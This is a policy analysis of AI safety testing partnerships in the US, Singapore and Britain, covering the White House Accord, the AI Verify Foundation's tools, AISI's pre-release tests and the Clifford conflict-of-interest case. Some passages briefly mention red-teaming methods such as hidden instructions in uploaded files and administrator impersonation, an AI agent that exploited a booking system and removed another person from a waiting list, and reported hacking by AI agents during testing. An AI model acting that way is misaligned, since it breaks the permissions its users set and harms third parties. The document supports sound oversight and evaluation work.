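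The letter came from an unusually broad coalition, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour limited government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market and lead to regulatory capture, where a public body serves the industry it oversees. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

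Thierer's description fits what happened to Anthropic in June better than it fits the framework, which a company can still decline to join. But his criticism shows that a secret voluntary system can disappoint people who want less regulation as well as those who want more. A company facing an ordinary licence requirement would at least know the rules and could challenge a refusal in court, whereas the June order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

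### The White House Accord

The administration next asked companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement that sets out four kinds of control for developers of frontier models. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

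The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But according to its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

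Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test its models but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not named in either of CAISI's announcements of testing agreements.

| Company | Announced testing agreement with CAISI | Named as attending the August briefing | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
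| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

On 3 December the administration met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. The White House said that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

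These dates make the accord more useful because the public can see whether a company has named an auditor on time. The content is still vague. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company may write its own, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a weak standard. The deadline for hiring the auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, did not mention publishing the audits or any penalty for missing a deadline.

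The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could solve part of this problem. But competitors that set rules together risk breaking competition law. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that private plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If NIST set the minimum standards in public, with advice from the companies, the auditors would have a common test and the companies would have less reason to fear such lawsuits.

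Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would include many of the accord's principles, and some states have already passed laws on incident reporting and safety audits. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to finish a report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, after the accord's first deadlines have passed.

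## Singapore: a foundation of companies that builds open testing tools

There is no common test for the outside auditors that American companies have promised to hire under the White House accord. Singapore has been building common tests since 2022, and companies help decide what goes into them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that promotes and regulates telecoms and media, set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop free software for testing AI. The foundation mainly deals with finished products, such as a bank's chatbot, rather than the frontier models inside them.

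### Who owns the foundation and who votes

*About the Foundation* describes the AI Verify Foundation as a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns. The foundation had about 200 member organisations when it published the results of its 2025 pilot. Those results include *What's next?*, a list of participants' requests.

The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter creates two classes of member, general and premier. General members have no vote. Each premier member appoints one voting representative to the Governing Committee, and these representatives elect the chair. The chair can add other people to the committee, but they can't vote.

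The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: IMDA, Amazon's AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. IBM owns Red Hat, so one corporate group has two of the nine votes. The foundation started with seven premier members, according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

A quorum is six representatives, so four votes can pass a decision when only six attend. Six votes can change the charter. On paper, the companies could therefore outvote IMDA on any matter before the committee.

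This gives the companies less power than it seems to, because the charter grants them no members' rights under company law and IMDA keeps an owner's control. The committee advises on strategy and membership and sets the direction for which tests the foundation builds next. Google or Microsoft could press for tests for invented facts before tests for bias, for example, but the committee doesn't decide whether anyone's product is safe.

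The charter doesn't mention fees. It leaves members' benefits and duties to separate agreements, and the foundation doesn't appear to publish any prices, so outsiders can't tell what a vote costs. Committee meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise, so the public would probably never find out if a company argued against a test that its own products would fail.

### The AI Verify toolkit

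The AI Verify toolkit tests conventional models, which sort cases into categories or predict a number. A bank might use such a model to decide who gets a loan. IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator launched the first version in May 2022 after consulting companies that included AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DBS Bank.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's documentation, a user supplies the model, a dataset of tables or images, and answers to a checklist about how the organisation manages the system. The user then runs the tests through a web page or by typing commands. The foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* specifies a computer with little more than 16 gigabytes of memory, so a company can run the tests in its own office without giving its model or customers' records to anyone else.

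The technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. A fairness test could show, for instance, that a loan model rejects reliable borrowers more often if they are women.

The toolkit includes SHAP, a method that explains a prediction by calculating how much each input raised or lowered it. Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a score of 0.60 and one applicant a score of 0.35. SHAP might attribute −0.20 to missed payments, −0.10 to a short time in the job and +0.05 to income, which together account for the difference. In principle, it calculates each figure by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score changes when that input is added.

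One of the robustness packages listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-foundation* uses a boundary attack. The software starts with an altered input that the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, making sure the model still gets it wrong. If the result is almost identical to the original, a tiny change is enough to make the model fail.

The toolkit combines the test results and checklist answers in a report, using a standard template or the company's own layout. The framework behind it has 11 principles, but the technical tests cover only three. The checklist alone covers the other eight, including safety, security and accountability.

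According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit verifies "claimed performance". Its report can therefore show whether a model does what its owner claims on the data the owner supplied, but it does not certify that the model is safe. If a lender's test data include hardly any applicants over 70, the report will contain little evidence of how the model treats them.

### Project Moonshot

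In May 2024, the foundation launched Project Moonshot, which tests applications built on large language models. The user connects it to an application, such as a chatbot, and installs the test data, which come separately. Moonshot then runs benchmarks, which the foundation compares to exam questions. One true-or-false question checks whether the application knows about food in Singapore by describing nasi lemak, a Malay coconut rice dish, as Indian.

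Moonshot also supports red-teaming. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes common methods, such as hiding malicious instructions in an uploaded file or pretending to be an administrator.

The main benchmarks follow IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing these applications. The 2025 draft covered invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The foundation now also lists bias in decision-making.

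The foundation recommends that users read their scores with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which questions were included in a limited test. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that fails 10 of 200 questions has a failure rate of 5%, but its rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The foundation also recommends reading the failed answers, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong opening time. As with the toolkit, a good score doesn't mean that the application is safe in situations the questions didn't cover.

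A newer version can run these tests automatically each time a company prepares to release an update, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-cicd*. This is useful because changing a chatbot's instructions can break a safeguard that worked before.

### Who maintains and uses the code

Both tools have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Non-members can also contribute to it if they accept the licence. Moonshot's early partners and contributors included the telecoms company Singtel, the American software company DataRobot, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation* announced that H2O.ai, another software company, would contribute benchmarks and code.

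Developers were still changing Moonshot's code on 3 February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*. New versions of the toolkit's core software came out in April and August 2025, according to piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine*.

Evidence of wide use is harder to find. In December 2025, 293 people had bookmarked Moonshot on the code-sharing site GitHub and 57 had made their own copies, according to Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*. DepScope's *aiverify-test-engine* put downloads of the toolkit's core at about 112 a week in spring 2026. These numbers are small for free software backed by some of the world's largest technology companies. They are also crude measures, because automated systems can inflate download counts, while a company that keeps a private copy is counted only once.

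The tools may have more influence through standards. In 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the proposal builds on the toolkit and the Starter Kit. If other countries adopt the standard, companies with no connection to the foundation could use its methods.

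### The pilot of 2025

The foundation and IMDA announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test generative AI in real workplaces. They paired 17 organisations that used it with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Most tests took place in March and April.

In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, organisations could not test applications they had built or deployed themselves, and each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, according to the ground rules in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation's brochure for the pilot lists an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and a program that summarises medical reports. Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person involved in their work.

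Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications meant for the public. They usually had to write test data for the particular job, and nobody had a suitable dataset ready. This is awkward for the foundation, because ready-made benchmarks are a large part of Moonshot. Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times in 2026 that generic tests were a useful start but not enough.

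The testers mostly relied on people or other language models to mark the answers. People are too slow to mark everything, but models can make mistakes, so the pilot's report recommends checking the models' marks against human ones. The report also advises testers to look at the steps inside an application. For example, a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy may have found the wrong document or misread the right one, and the final answer alone won't show which.

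### The Sandbox and the new accreditation scheme

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The foundation introduces companies to possible testers, and the two sides choose each other after commercial discussions. By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13.

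That group included a Changi General Hospital chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatments and doses, and MangaChat, which offers emotional support to children. The public may never learn how well either did, because under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the company and its tester. Participants publish a case study on how they ran the tests, but they don't have to include the results. IMDA sees the results only if the company or the tester asks it to, and a company can exclude regulators altogether.

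This secrecy makes sense for a programme that wants to learn how to test, since few hospitals would volunteer if a bad score might become public. But it leaves a parent who is considering MangaChat with little information about it. The testers' independence is also limited. They may work for free in the hope of winning a paying customer later, which gives them a reason to be lenient. IMDA and the foundation have been working on paying part of the fees, but the money would go to the company rather than directly to its tester.

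Several pilot participants wanted an accreditation scheme for testers. The foundation announced one in May 2026, and on 14 October it accredited the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation checks firms' technical skill, finances, track record and capacity, and charges no fee. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) that accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that the systems these firms test are safe.

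Resaro asked for formal accreditation during the pilot, and it now has the foundation's approval, which it can show customers. As a premier member, it also has a vote on the Governing Committee, which guides the foundation's strategy. There is no evidence of favouritism. The other four firms are not premier members, and the charter doesn't make the Governing Committee responsible for choosing which testers to accredit. But the foundation's description of the scheme leaves out who assessed Resaro and whether its representative stood aside from discussions about the scheme.

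Also on 14 October, IMDA released a second starter kit, for testing AI agents. Ng gave the example of an agent that was supposed to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who looked only at the final result might see a successful booking. Testers using the kit therefore examine everything the agent did along the way, including which tools and data it used and whether it kept to its permissions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell AI agents, were among the more than 20 companies IMDA consulted on the kit, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

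### How this differs from the British arrangements

| | AI Verify tools and Sandbox | Home Office deepfake framework | AISI's pre-release tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they test | Finished AI systems | Deepfake detectors | Frontier models |
| Who runs the tests | The system's owner or an outside tester | The Home Office and its partners | AISI |
| Can outsiders inspect the method? | Yes, for the open tools | No | Partly |
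| Who sees the results? | The owner and any tester; others if the owner agrees | The government; it has published none | AISI and the developer; they publish some |
| What formal say do companies have? | Premier members vote on the tools' direction | Not public | They decide whether to give access |

A supplier that doubts a score can check it with Singapore's open tools, as it can with AISI's Inspect, but not with the Home Office's secret framework. Well-known outside evaluators' use of Inspect is better documented than their use of Moonshot.

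Membership also spreads influence more widely than a deal with one company does. Microsoft has one vote in nine at the foundation, and Google and AWS would have good reason to object if it tried to bias a test in favour of its own products. This protection doesn't work when the companies want the same thing. Most of the premier members sell AI, so they could all prefer cheap, voluntary tests that they can run themselves. NIST's consortium has far more members, but that doesn't solve this problem.

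The main weakness is that a company can run the open tools in private, fix the easy problems and publish only the flattering results. The Sandbox partly addresses this by requiring an outside tester, but IMDA may not know when a Sandbox application has failed, whereas AISI sees its own results. Britain has moved towards Singapore's approach for ordinary business systems. In June 2026 the government and BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a group to build trust in AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

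Singapore has moved towards Britain's approach for frontier models. On 12 June 2026, it signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways to test them, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026). On 14 October, Anthropic signed another, which includes technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. A bad finding about the company's models could therefore reduce the value of a large public investment.

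## Conflicts of interest and how they have been handled

Singapore's stake in Anthropic has not caused a public dispute. In Britain, a public dispute arose in September 2026 when the chair of a state research funder took a job at Anthropic.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA, which funds high-risk research, since it began in 2022. He also helped found AISI, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025.

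McDonald (2026), the science minister, later described what happened in a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They applied the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies and decided in August that he could stay at ARIA. Clifford would stand aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The top official at DBIST, the department that sponsors ARIA, agreed to these terms.

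Anthropic and Clifford announced his new job on 2 September. He would be managing director of international affairs, leading the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that remaining ARIA chair while working for Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, published as the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to be managed by recusal.

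On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since MPs can make a post very hard to keep without asking the person in it to resign.

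Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked Clifford to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a successor, as Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported. McDonald listed stricter terms for those two months:

- Clifford should stand aside from discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
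- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and should keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA should also take care over how it shared sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector.
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford should stay out of any papers or talks about possible ones.
- He should not use the chair's position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
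- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concern as early as possible.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these safeguards and on any problems.

By early December there was no public sign of a successor or of what ARIA had put in its fortnightly reports. The rule on fundraising turned out to matter. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation on 18 November, according to NTV's *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026), so it was probably preparing the sale while Clifford was still at ARIA.

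### What recusal could cover

Anthropic first told the press that Clifford would "recuse himself from any Anthropic-related business at Aria". Recusal would work for a decision on whether to give Anthropic a grant. But as Onwurah pointed out, much of the research ARIA funds is about AI or uses it, and many decisions about that research could affect Anthropic without mentioning it. For example, ARIA might fund a rival's technology, or a biology project that would become a large customer for AI models.

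ARIA and Anthropic were also among the first backers of the Alignment Project. The September terms stopped ARIA from agreeing new partnerships with Anthropic, but McDonald did not mention existing links like this one.

The phrase "disproportionate benefit" leaves a lot to judgement too. If ARIA paid for research into cheaper AI chips, every developer would benefit, so Clifford could arguably take part in the decision. A rule that kept him out of everything to do with AI would have been clearer, but it would also have excluded ARIA's chair from much of its work.

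Recusal also doesn't address the confidential information a chair already has. Darling (2026) objected in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that an Anthropic executive would have such information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic has bought several start-ups, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. The terms barred Clifford from using confidential information, but nobody could easily check whether he did. The fortnightly reports would cover only the conflicts that Clifford or ARIA had noticed, and there was time for only about three reports between McDonald's letter and 6 November.

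There is no evidence that Clifford misused information or favoured Anthropic. The two-month transition was a reasonable compromise, because an immediate departure would have left ARIA without a permanent chair.

The August decision is harder to defend. Clifford said in his resignation statement that he had completed his first full term that month. Unless the department had already renewed the appointment, it had an obvious opportunity to choose someone else. It wrote the stricter terms only after MPs objected, which suggests that the first set was too narrow. McDonald said he was confident in the terms for the transition, but also asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

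He did not publish the August assessment or answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked Reynolds to provide the assessment and the criteria behind it by 11 September. Byrne also complained that the department had not told the committee about the resignation. No reply appears to have been published.

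Sovereign AI, another government body, was more open when it appointed Suzanne Ashman as its managing partner in August. That month it published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), which described a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers took no part. If DBIST had published a similar statement about Clifford in August, MPs could have objected before he took the job.

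ARIA was already under pressure over its American links. Darling cited an investigation by the news site Democracy for Sale, which found that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to US technology firms and venture capital groups. On 8 September, after criticism in the Lords, ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, defended its partnerships with US investors, arguing that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility" (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026).

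### People who move between government and AI companies

Clifford's case was unusual because he planned to do both jobs at once. Many others have moved from British politics to technology companies. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who had AISI set up, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former political adviser Liam Booth-Smith works for Anthropic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs until January 2025.

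People also move between government and technology companies. Joanna Shields, Britain's first minister for internet safety, has held senior posts at Google, Facebook and the drug discovery company BenevolentAI, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*.

People also move between government and AI companies in the United States. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, went to OpenAI in 2026. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board that February, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Liddell had been a Microsoft executive before entering government.

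Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, former ministers should seek advice on any job they want to take within two years of leaving office. The adviser can suggest conditions, such as a ban on lobbying, but cannot block the job. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak agreed not to lobby and to give the salary from his new work to charity. The government has abolished the committee that used to give this advice, but the rules remain.

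Grant Shapps, who left office as defence secretary in July 2024, became chair of the defence company Cambridge Aerospace. In April 2026 the government announced a contract to buy interceptor missiles from the company. In May 2026 the adviser wrote to Shapps about his compliance with the earlier advice (*Correspondence*, 2026). The adviser can therefore respond to a possible breach, but sometimes only after the government has signed a contract.

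These rules are designed for people who have left office, but Clifford was still in post. McDonald mentioned only the code for board members. Byrne asked Reynolds whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies.

The main concern at AISI is the technical staff. The institute has more than 100, including people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to NTV. A tester might be lenient with a former employer or a company they would like to join. No government can match the money AI companies offer. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth $216 billion at the flotation price, or about $41 million each on average, and even recent recruits had about $20 million.

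AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest when he took on the job of setting up the institute in 2023. The sale has cost him at least $10 million in lost gains. He said he sold partly because of the corruption he had seen during the pandemic. Matt Clifford had sold his shares in Faculty, an AI company, while advising the government on AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). Selling shares ends a financial interest completely, whereas someone with a senior job at a company still has an interest in it even if they recuse themselves from selected decisions.

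There are strong reasons to let staff move between AISI and AI companies. Few people know how to break a frontier model's safeguards, and most of them learned at the companies that build such models. In 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's biological safeguards, which a team without that experience might have missed. If AISI banned its staff from returning to industry, many would never join. Former testers can also be useful to a company because they know what a government evaluation requires.

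Darling objects to such moves mainly because of access. Clifford met ministers and officials as a champion of British companies, and those contacts would now help an American competitor of the same companies. City AM was more concerned that officials who expect to work in the industry might make different decisions while still in office, an effect it called difficult to measure. A lobbying ban helps limit the use of contacts after officials leave, but it does not address the decisions they make in office.

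A narrower rule could help at AISI without driving people away. AISI could require testers to tell it when they start job talks with a developer, and to stop working on that developer's models. Their colleagues could then recheck any recent evaluation. This would use some staff time, but far less than a ban would.

### The seven cases compared

The table sets the four sorts of conflict beside the main safeguard in each partnership.

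| Partnership | Companies help set the test | The tester depends on companies | Safety work is tied to sales | People have ties to both sides | Main safeguard | Has it faced a public test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office deepfake tests | Possibly; Microsoft's influence is unclear | Slightly | Yes | No known case | Unpublished conflicts assessment for the supplier network | No |
| AISI's pre-release tests | No; AISI chooses the tests | Yes, for access | Through the general agreements | Yes, among technical staff | The chair sold shares; AISI runs its own tests | Partly; AISI disclosed hacking by Mythos 5 agents |
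| General agreements | Not directly | Yes, for access | Yes | Possibly, through engineers on loan | A promise that purchases will be unaffected | Partly; OpenAI's agreement did not save its place in GOV.UK Chat |
| Alignment Project and LASR | Backers may score research proposals | Yes, for money and computing power | Possibly, through cloud credits | Yes, among the fund's advisers | Expert panel and pooled money | Partly; a grant paid for an unflattering study |
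| Child abuse imagery testing | Developers advise on the conditions | Yes, if the IWF tests its members' models | No known case | No known case | None yet | No |
| US agreements | Yes, through NIST's consortium | Less; the government can restrict exports | Yes, through military contracts | Yes | Outside auditors, due by 31 December | No |
| Singapore's foundation | Yes; premier members vote on its direction | Some testers hope for later work | Yes | No known case | Several companies share the votes; the code is open | No |

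Recusal would do little about most of these conflicts, because a company can't recuse itself from its own business. Better safeguards limit what the company controls or let others check its work. For example, AISI chooses its own tests, and anyone can inspect Singapore's code.

The Mythos 5 disclosure is the best evidence in the table that a safeguard works, although the public would expect AISI to report a danger like that. A less dramatic fault in a named product would be a harder test, because AISI could stay silent without anyone noticing. Clifford's recusal terms faced more public pressure than any safeguard in the table, and the arrangement that let him keep both jobs lasted less than a week.

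### Evidence that conflicts change findings

None of this shows that a conflict has changed the result of an AI safety test. The best evidence on whether conflicts change results comes from medicine, where researchers have compared large numbers of studies with and without company money. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence.

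Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). For example, if 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as random assignment of patients to treatments, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. So a reader could find nothing wrong with a study's methods and still get a biased picture. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing result unpublished. Manufacturers may also sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think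 will work, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

There is much less evidence on AI. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models with secret tests. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it evaluated their models. Because the tests are secret, outsiders can't check whether they favour a client.

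The two researchers simulated a mild version of this problem, in which nobody cheats. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the expert staff of two rival companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller Mistral model on each set of answers. The two copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better.

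| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (51%) | 396 (49%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39%) | 489 (61%) |

Changing the judge moved each copy's share by about 12 percentage points. On the Elo scale, which ranks models by who beats whom, the first copy scored 1003 with GPT-4o as judge and 959 with Claude. Developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points, so the 44-point difference between judges could easily change which model seems to be ahead.

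The experiment had no neutral judge, so it can't show which judge was biased or by how much. Claude's copy may have been better, and GPT-4o may have been too generous to its own. No money was involved, so the result is evidence about shared taste, not payment. Bansal and Maini noted that they did not see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Maini works at DatologyAI, which curates training data, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

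### What carries over to AI testing

When one model grades another's answers, as in Singapore's pilot and some tests on Inspect, the grader might be biased towards a model from its own developer or one trained on the grader's answers. Testers can reduce this risk with little effort by using graders from several developers. Human testers could be biased in a similar way if they trained at one company and share its assumptions about which dangers matter.

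The medical evidence also supports publishing the test plan in advance, or at least filing it with someone independent. Much like a drug trial's sponsor, AI testers have choices to make, such as where to set a deepfake detector's threshold or which results from Singapore's tools to publish.

The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials does not apply to AISI's tests. A drug company often designs and pays for the trial of its own product, while the British government pays for AISI's tests and AISI runs them. AISI does depend on developers for access, but no one has measured how much such dependence changes findings. Measuring it would require many evaluations of similar models by testers with and without ties to the developers, and most evaluation results are secret.

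The direction of the bias may also differ. A drug company wants its product to be found safe and effective. An AI developer also wants its model to be found safe, but a finding that the model is exceptionally good at hacking can serve as advertising. AISI itself has some interest in alarming results because they help justify its budget. Its warnings may still be right, but this interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind them, as one would with a reassuring result.

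The figures from medicine are most relevant where a company pays its own examiner, as Irregular's customers do. The auditors that American developers have promised to hire will be in much the same position, since each developer will choose and pay its own.

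## Who can hold the partners to account

A tester that depends on a company can still do honest work, but outsiders have more reason to trust it if someone else can check the work and act on the findings. Few of the seven partnerships fully pass Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires openness, a forum that can demand answers, and consequences.

| Partnership | Are the terms public? | Are the results public? | Can anyone compel a partner to take part? | What follows if a tool or model fails? | Who outside can check the work? |
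|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office deepfake tests | The supplier network's contract is; any agreement with Microsoft isn't | No | No | A detector may lose government sales; no announced penalty | MPs and the National Audit Office can ask questions; nobody can repeat the tests |
| AISI's pre-release tests | Mostly not | Some | No | AISI can advise, but the developer decides | Select committees; anyone can run the public tests on a released model |
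| General agreements | Yes, except Google DeepMind's research MoU | Little beyond announcements | No | Nothing specified | MPs, and anyone who makes a freedom of information request |
| Alignment Project and LASR | The Alignment Project's rules for applicants are; its backers' agreements aren't | Papers as they appear; only part of LASR's work | No, though grantees must meet their conditions | The funder can stop paying a grantee | Other researchers, for published work |
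| Child abuse imagery testing | The Act is; individual permissions may not be | No duty to publish | No | The testing power creates no duty to fix a model | Parliament, when it votes on the regulations |
| US agreements | The accord is; the testing agreements and review framework aren't | Rarely | Not formally, but developers know officials can restrict exports | The Commerce Department can restrict a model | Congress, and outside auditors once companies hire them |
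| Singapore's foundation | The charter is; members' side agreements aren't | Only if the company agrees | No | Nothing automatic | Anyone can inspect the open tools |

The American government has the strongest sanction, as Anthropic found in June, but it has never published the standard it applied. In Britain, MPs can question ministers, officials and companies in public, but nobody can stop a developer from releasing a model.

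### What British MPs have found out

On 8 July 2026, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release. The transcript is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Narayan replied that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to such access. He said Britain was also the only one of these countries that received unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited AISI's expertise for this, and said that anyone proposing a different method should have to justify the change against that record.

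Maynard also questioned the quality of the tests. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a compressed testing period. Narayan countered that AISI had evaluated the models, pointed to its results in the companies' safety documents, and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, because testers can evaluate a model but run out of time to learn enough about it. A developer can also change the safeguards after testing ends.

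The minister, Narayan, agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop the models from being released. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, and described Britain's access as "very tenuous". He had also told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from the three companies, but that was out of date by 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

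Committees can put awkward answers on the record only if witnesses turn up. AISI took almost two months to answer the Business and Trade Committee's July request for a meeting, and then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Liam Byrne wrote for the committee on 7 September to tell Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that the meeting was central to the committee's inquiry into AI and work. He asked for a response by 15 September and copied the letter to the AI minister.

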